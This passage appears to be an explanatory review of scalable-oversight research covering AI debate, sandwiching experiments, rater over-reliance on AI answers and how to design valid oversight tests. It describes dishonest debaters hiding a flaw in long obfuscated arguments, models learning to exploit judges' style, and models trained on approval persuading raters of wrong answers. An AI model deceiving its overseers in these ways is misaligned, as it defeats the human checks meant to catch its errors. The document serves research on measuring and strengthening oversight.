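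Average accuracy can also hide differences between human and AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges scored 70.1% after debates and GPT-4o scored 69.8%. AI judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds scored up to 78.5%, higher than the people they were meant to resemble. AI judges also don't get bored, and a phrase that sways them may have no effect on a person. Only testing human judges can show whether they would check a critic's claims or just accept them.

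### When nobody can find the flaw

In the example about primes, the opponent has to know which half of the range contains the error. A dishonest debater could instead make a long argument in which every step looks plausible but one is wrong, and neither side can tell which. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in a 2020 post.

Suppose such an argument has 100 steps, and the honest debater knows from other evidence that its conclusion is false. If the debater can challenge only one step, it has to pick at random and has a 1% chance of showing the judge the flaw. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some are sound, and opponents won't find a flaw in those either.

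One theoretical reply is to change the rules of debate so that the honest side has less work to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. The debaters predict what people would say about each step, and people answer only the few questions that the judging procedure requires. In 2025 the same researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to address obfuscated arguments directly. One AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second doesn't have to find the exact flaw.

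The 2023 guarantees treat human judgments as correct by definition, so if people share a bias about some step, the procedure will reach the biased answer.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for people who make mistakes. They analyze one person questioning one AI model, not a two-sided debate. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer repeatedly picks a requirement at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and compares it with the records. One failed check rejects the schedule, and enough passed checks lead to acceptance. The chance that a false claim passes a check is at most:

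1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. Suppose q is 0.5 and c is 0.95. A false claim then passes each check at most 52.5% of the time and passes five in a row at most 4% of the time. But a single mistake can also reject a true claim, so even if the model answers every question well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after five checks is only 77% (0.95⁵).

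Weaker checks make this much worse. If each correct check exposes a false claim only one time in ten, the judge needs 31 passes to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim drops to 20%. A debate opponent who knows where the flaw is could avoid this by pointing the judge to it, but with an obfuscated argument, the opponent can do no better than a random check.

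The analysis takes the person's reliability as given without measuring it, and the simulations used a second AI model in place of the person. A developer who wants to use the formula would first have to test how often real reviewers do each kind of check correctly.

### Running a debate

Debate is most useful when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and can show the judge the part that settles the question. For example, a landlord's right to deduct cleaning costs from a deposit might depend on one clause in a 40-page lease, which a debater can quote. Debate is less suited to deciding whether a scratched floor counts as normal wear, because no quote settles it. If the judge has time to read everything, a single critique takes less effort and may work just as well.

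Before relying on debate, the developer should test it on questions with known correct answers. The test should compare debate with the model's own answer, a single critique, and both sides' quotes without the arguments. If judges do as well with only the quotes, reading the arguments takes time without making them more accurate.

The judge should see confirmed quotes and be able to read the surrounding lines, since an accurate quote can mislead out of context. Both debaters should commit to an answer at the start, get the same number of words and appear in random order. The judge should also have to wait another round before deciding, both after the opening statements and after any change of mind. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 25% of mistaken verdicts in debates came after a single round, and 8% came right after the judge switched sides.

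Asking judges for a probability rather than just a verdict helps the developer decide which cases need another look. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts with less than 75% confidence, the remaining 65% were right 94% of the time. The ones they set aside must have been right only about 77% of the time. But even judges who were at least 95% sure in the 2023 debates were right only 88% of the time.

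In 38% of the mistaken verdicts in those debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. The researchers attributed only 8% to rhetoric. But models trained on thousands of verdicts could become much better at exploiting style than student debaters. To check for this, a developer can rewrite some arguments in a flat tone without changing their facts or quotes, and show the two versions to different judges. The verdicts should stay the same. Swapping a decisive quote for an irrelevant one should change the verdicts, and if it doesn't, the judges aren't using the evidence. If the wrong side wins more often on gold questions as training continues, the debaters are learning to fool the judges.

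## Testing whether assisted raters beat simple trust in the AI

A judge or rater who believes a model that is usually right will score well without checking anything, and people can easily mistake that score for good oversight. A useful test has to show that AI-assisted raters do better than raters who simply believe the AI.

### Putting the AI between laypeople and experts

Researchers can run such tests by sandwiching, a method that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to the AI's ability, which lies between that of laypeople and that of experts. Irving and Askell had anticipated the idea in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned it into a procedure:

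1. Choose a task that experts can judge and laypeople can't. The AI should know more about it than the laypeople but still make frequent mistakes.
2. Get gold labels from experts and hide them from the participants.
3. Have laypeople judge the task with the AI's help, using the oversight method under test. They can't ask an expert or read anything an expert has written.
4. Compare their verdicts with the gold labels.
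5. If they did badly, change the method and try again.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or medical literature themselves. Doctors then grade the result. The eventual aim is a method that works on the first attempt at a new task, because a developer who needs it won't have experts to point out mistakes.

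The score from step 4 means little by itself. It needs four comparisons:

| Comparison | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|
| Unaided person | Whether the help improves on what people can do alone |
| AI alone | Whether involving a person improves on the AI's own answers |
| Person who simply defers to the AI | Whether raters are checking the AI's answers or just accepting them |
| Expert | How much room for improvement is left |

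A person who always defers to the AI gets the same score as the AI. But people can defer selectively, answering when they know and copying the AI when they don't. This can score higher than either the person or the AI alone, even if nobody checks the AI's work. A developer can estimate the score from selective deference by recording participants' own answers and confidence before they see the AI's answers, then replacing the unsure answers with the AI's.

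Some studies with AI judges now report most of these figures. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the accuracy of the judge alone and each advising model alone next to its debate results, so readers can see whether the judge was more or less accurate than its advisers after debate.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough to read the story. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and reset the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer.

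A data company recruited five people for each question set, MMLU and QuALITY. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The researchers left out one person from each group because, unaided, those two scored far above the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and better than the model.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
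| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of several methods | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone on both sets, but these results come from only four people per set. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody overseeing a real system would have. Seeing the answers doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the questions to the second.

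The model also made participants more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy. When the combined vote was at the scale's maximum confidence, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept and said that chatting with a model was not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

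### Answering when sure and deferring otherwise

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts to see where the improvement came from. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

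A rough calculation shows that simple trust in the model could explain the participants' assisted score. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores about 57%, like the unaided participants. Suppose this person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the same as its overall score when asked directly. The person then scores about 75% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57), which is what the participants scored with the model's help.

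That probably overstates the effect, because questions that stump people tend to be harder for models too. The message counts aren't conclusive either, since people would talk longer about hard questions even if the conversation helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that selective deference may explain some of the gain.

The explanation works less well for QuALITY, where the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. Participants checked what the model told them by asking it for quotes and then searching the story for them.

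Selective deference stops helping as models improve. Suppose the person above is still right on 95% of the answers they think they know, but the model is now right 98% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers when sure and defers otherwise, their combined accuracy is 96.7%, which is lower than the model's alone. A developer relying on the 2022 result would lose the benefit of selective deference just as the model became harder to check.

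### When conversation did worse than copying

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few laypeople could answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an earlier and longer version of the article, describes the first in detail. In that experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers told them the model was usually but not always right, and passed on the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful.

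Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. But the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them (p = 0.007).

Half of the participants had first read arguments by the model for both answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the groups' improvement did not differ significantly. The arguments made participants more accurate on the questions the model had gotten wrong, and not measurably less accurate on the rest. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs to be replicated, but the result resembles what Zachary Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges in debates.

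### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Participants in the first experiment couldn't look anything up and spent only about seven minutes per question. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 each. For every question, they recorded how likely they thought each option was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, revised their estimate, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

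| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with suggestions on what to look up | 73% |
| Online research without any AI (ten people) | 73% |

Neither group beat the model. On average, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong, though less so than when they were right. Many participants who found no evidence against an answer treated that as support for it. After one such search, a participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Offering later participants $15 for each correct answer didn't remove the effect.

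Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI made good researchers less accurate, but a larger study could test this.

In the published article, Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results apply only to these simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They used only two-option questions and didn't test longer debates or expert raters. The suggestions were also weak. Specialists examined those for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

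Within those limits, the second result is fairly firm, because participants' scores varied so little that these suggestions are unlikely to have raised the average score on these questions by more than about one percentage point. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had worked better than showing people a leading model's answer and argument. DeepMind's fact-checking study comes close to an exception, because its raters did better when they saw the evidence without the verdict.

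### How a good total can hide a failure

In a hypothetical test, raters judge 100 questions with two options each, and the AI is right on 80. Unaided raters are right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right.

| Rater | Correct where the AI is right, out of 80 | Correct where the AI is wrong, out of 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the AI | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
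| Checks the AI's answer | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The rater answers 60 questions correctly alone and 80 when checking the AI's answers. But on the 20 questions the AI gets wrong, the rater's correct answers fall from 12 to 8. A developer who looked only at the total would miss that the help had made the rater worse on the questions that need oversight.

The raters in the last two rows have the same total, but their labels would affect training very differently. Labels from the rater who always accepts the AI's answer only repeat that answer. The rater who checks corrects eight mistakes but also marks eight correct answers as wrong, so half of that rater's changes are errors.

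If the AI improves to 95% accuracy and this rater still rejects 10% of its correct answers and catches 40% of its mistakes, the rater scores 87.5% on average. Always accepting the AI's answer would score 95%. At these rates, checking raises the score only when the AI is right less than 80% of the time.

Real results can be split in the same way. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had gotten wrong. Their overall score of 71% implies that they missed about 100 of the 576 it had gotten right, so they introduced more mistakes than they fixed.

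Calibration scores, which compare people's stated probabilities with the outcomes, can be misleading too. Participants who had read both arguments were better at spotting the model's mistakes, but their calibration scores were worse because they trusted the model less and it was usually right.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports existing beliefs. Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias. For example, a rater may believe a false deadline for returning a deposit because an AI stated it, search for that deadline, find it on a page about a different state's law, and take the page as proof.

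*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias causes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favorably.

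Xu and colleagues measured how often people adopted an AI's suggestions on questions where its confidence was low. People did so 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The 16-point gap shows they had some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

A common way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to have people make their own judgment before they see its answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that this works. But the freelancers in Recchia's study also gave an estimate first, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. Judging first may help only people who know enough about the subject to make a sound judgment.

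Their experiment also allows another explanation. GPT-4 may have been wrong on questions where the easiest pages to find are misleading, so research could have misled even people who had never seen its answer. To separate the two explanations, a developer could have some raters do their research before seeing the AI's answer and others after. To measure automation bias directly, the developer could show all raters the same answer but tell some that an AI wrote it and others that a person did.

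Hiding the AI's answer doesn't always prevent these biases, because raters may guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The person may already expect the answer to be yes, because the model is usually right about other things and their employer would like the claim to be true.

### Checks for a valid test

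A developer who wants to know whether an oversight method works should check the following:

1. **Results where the AI is wrong.** Report how many of the AI's mistakes raters caught and how many of its correct answers they rejected. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring both in any test of how well people use AI.
2. **Enough mistakes to measure.** A model that is right 95% of the time makes only about five mistakes in 100 items. Adding more of its mistakes to the test gives better estimates, but it may also make raters more alert than they would be at work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which experts stopped watching closely when a machine was reliably right and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. The developer should therefore also run a test with the normal share of mistakes.
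3. **Harder items.** A method may work only on questions that raters could almost answer alone. Recchia and colleagues point out that an earlier study of debate found better results with more capable judges but kept the questions equally difficult, so those judges may simply have known more of the answers.
4. **Stronger models.** Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often weaker AI models could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings, the estimate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code. Both fell further when the overseen models were stronger.
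5. **Practiced raters.** After weeks with the same assistant, raters may know its typical mistakes, or they may have stopped looking for them. They may also have become good enough at the task not to need it, as some of DeepMind's raters apparently did.
6. **Systems trained to persuade.** People approved more wrong answers after models had trained on approval, so a test with an untrained assistant can be too easy. The 72 cases in which Recchia's participants corrected GPT-3.5 show why. In 40 of them, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had simply changed its mind and argued for the right answer. A model that told a consistent false story would give raters neither advantage.

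The test also needs enough participants and questions to detect a realistic benefit. Xu and colleagues calculated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an improvement as small as the 0.4 points they observed.

### When no expert knows the answer

Sandwiching stops working once the AI is better than the experts, because nobody can then supply the gold labels. A method that passed every test up to that point might still fail beyond it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that today's models are unusually easy to catch, since they often state their bad intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A method that succeeds with them may depend on these obvious signs.

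Bowkis and colleagues suggest having assisted laypeople judge an AI's predictions, or its plan for the next experiment, on research that scientists completed after the AI's training data ends. The researchers running the test know how the work turned out, but the result can't have been in the AI's training data. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so more finished research is available for testing them. But such a test can only include problems that people have solved, and the hardest problems for oversight may be ones they can't.

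A program can replace the expert on tasks where it can easily check the answers. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these include some logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. A developer could hide the program's verdicts from assisted raters and test whether the raters reach the same verdicts, even on problems that no expert could judge alone. Success would be weaker evidence that assisted raters can handle questions of judgment, such as whether a safety experiment is convincing, because those might require different skills.

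Several specialists may also be able to judge together what none of them can judge alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy when experts can only rule out wrong answers. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, each from a different specialty. A heart specialist may be able to say only that it isn't the heart disease. If the option that experts rule out is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones, then:

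accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of cases in which the AI chose the option the expert ruled out)

An AI that chose the excluded disease in 8% of cases would have an estimated accuracy of 76%. This estimate needs about 3.6 times as many cases to be as precise as one based on full gold labels. It still depends on a competent expert for every option.

Even without experts, a developer can check raters' answers for contradictions. If two raters disagree on 30 of 100 questions with two options, one of them must be wrong each time, so they can't both score above 85. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning for groups of AI judges. The method can rule out some claims about how accurate the judges are, but it can't prove that any of their decisions is correct.
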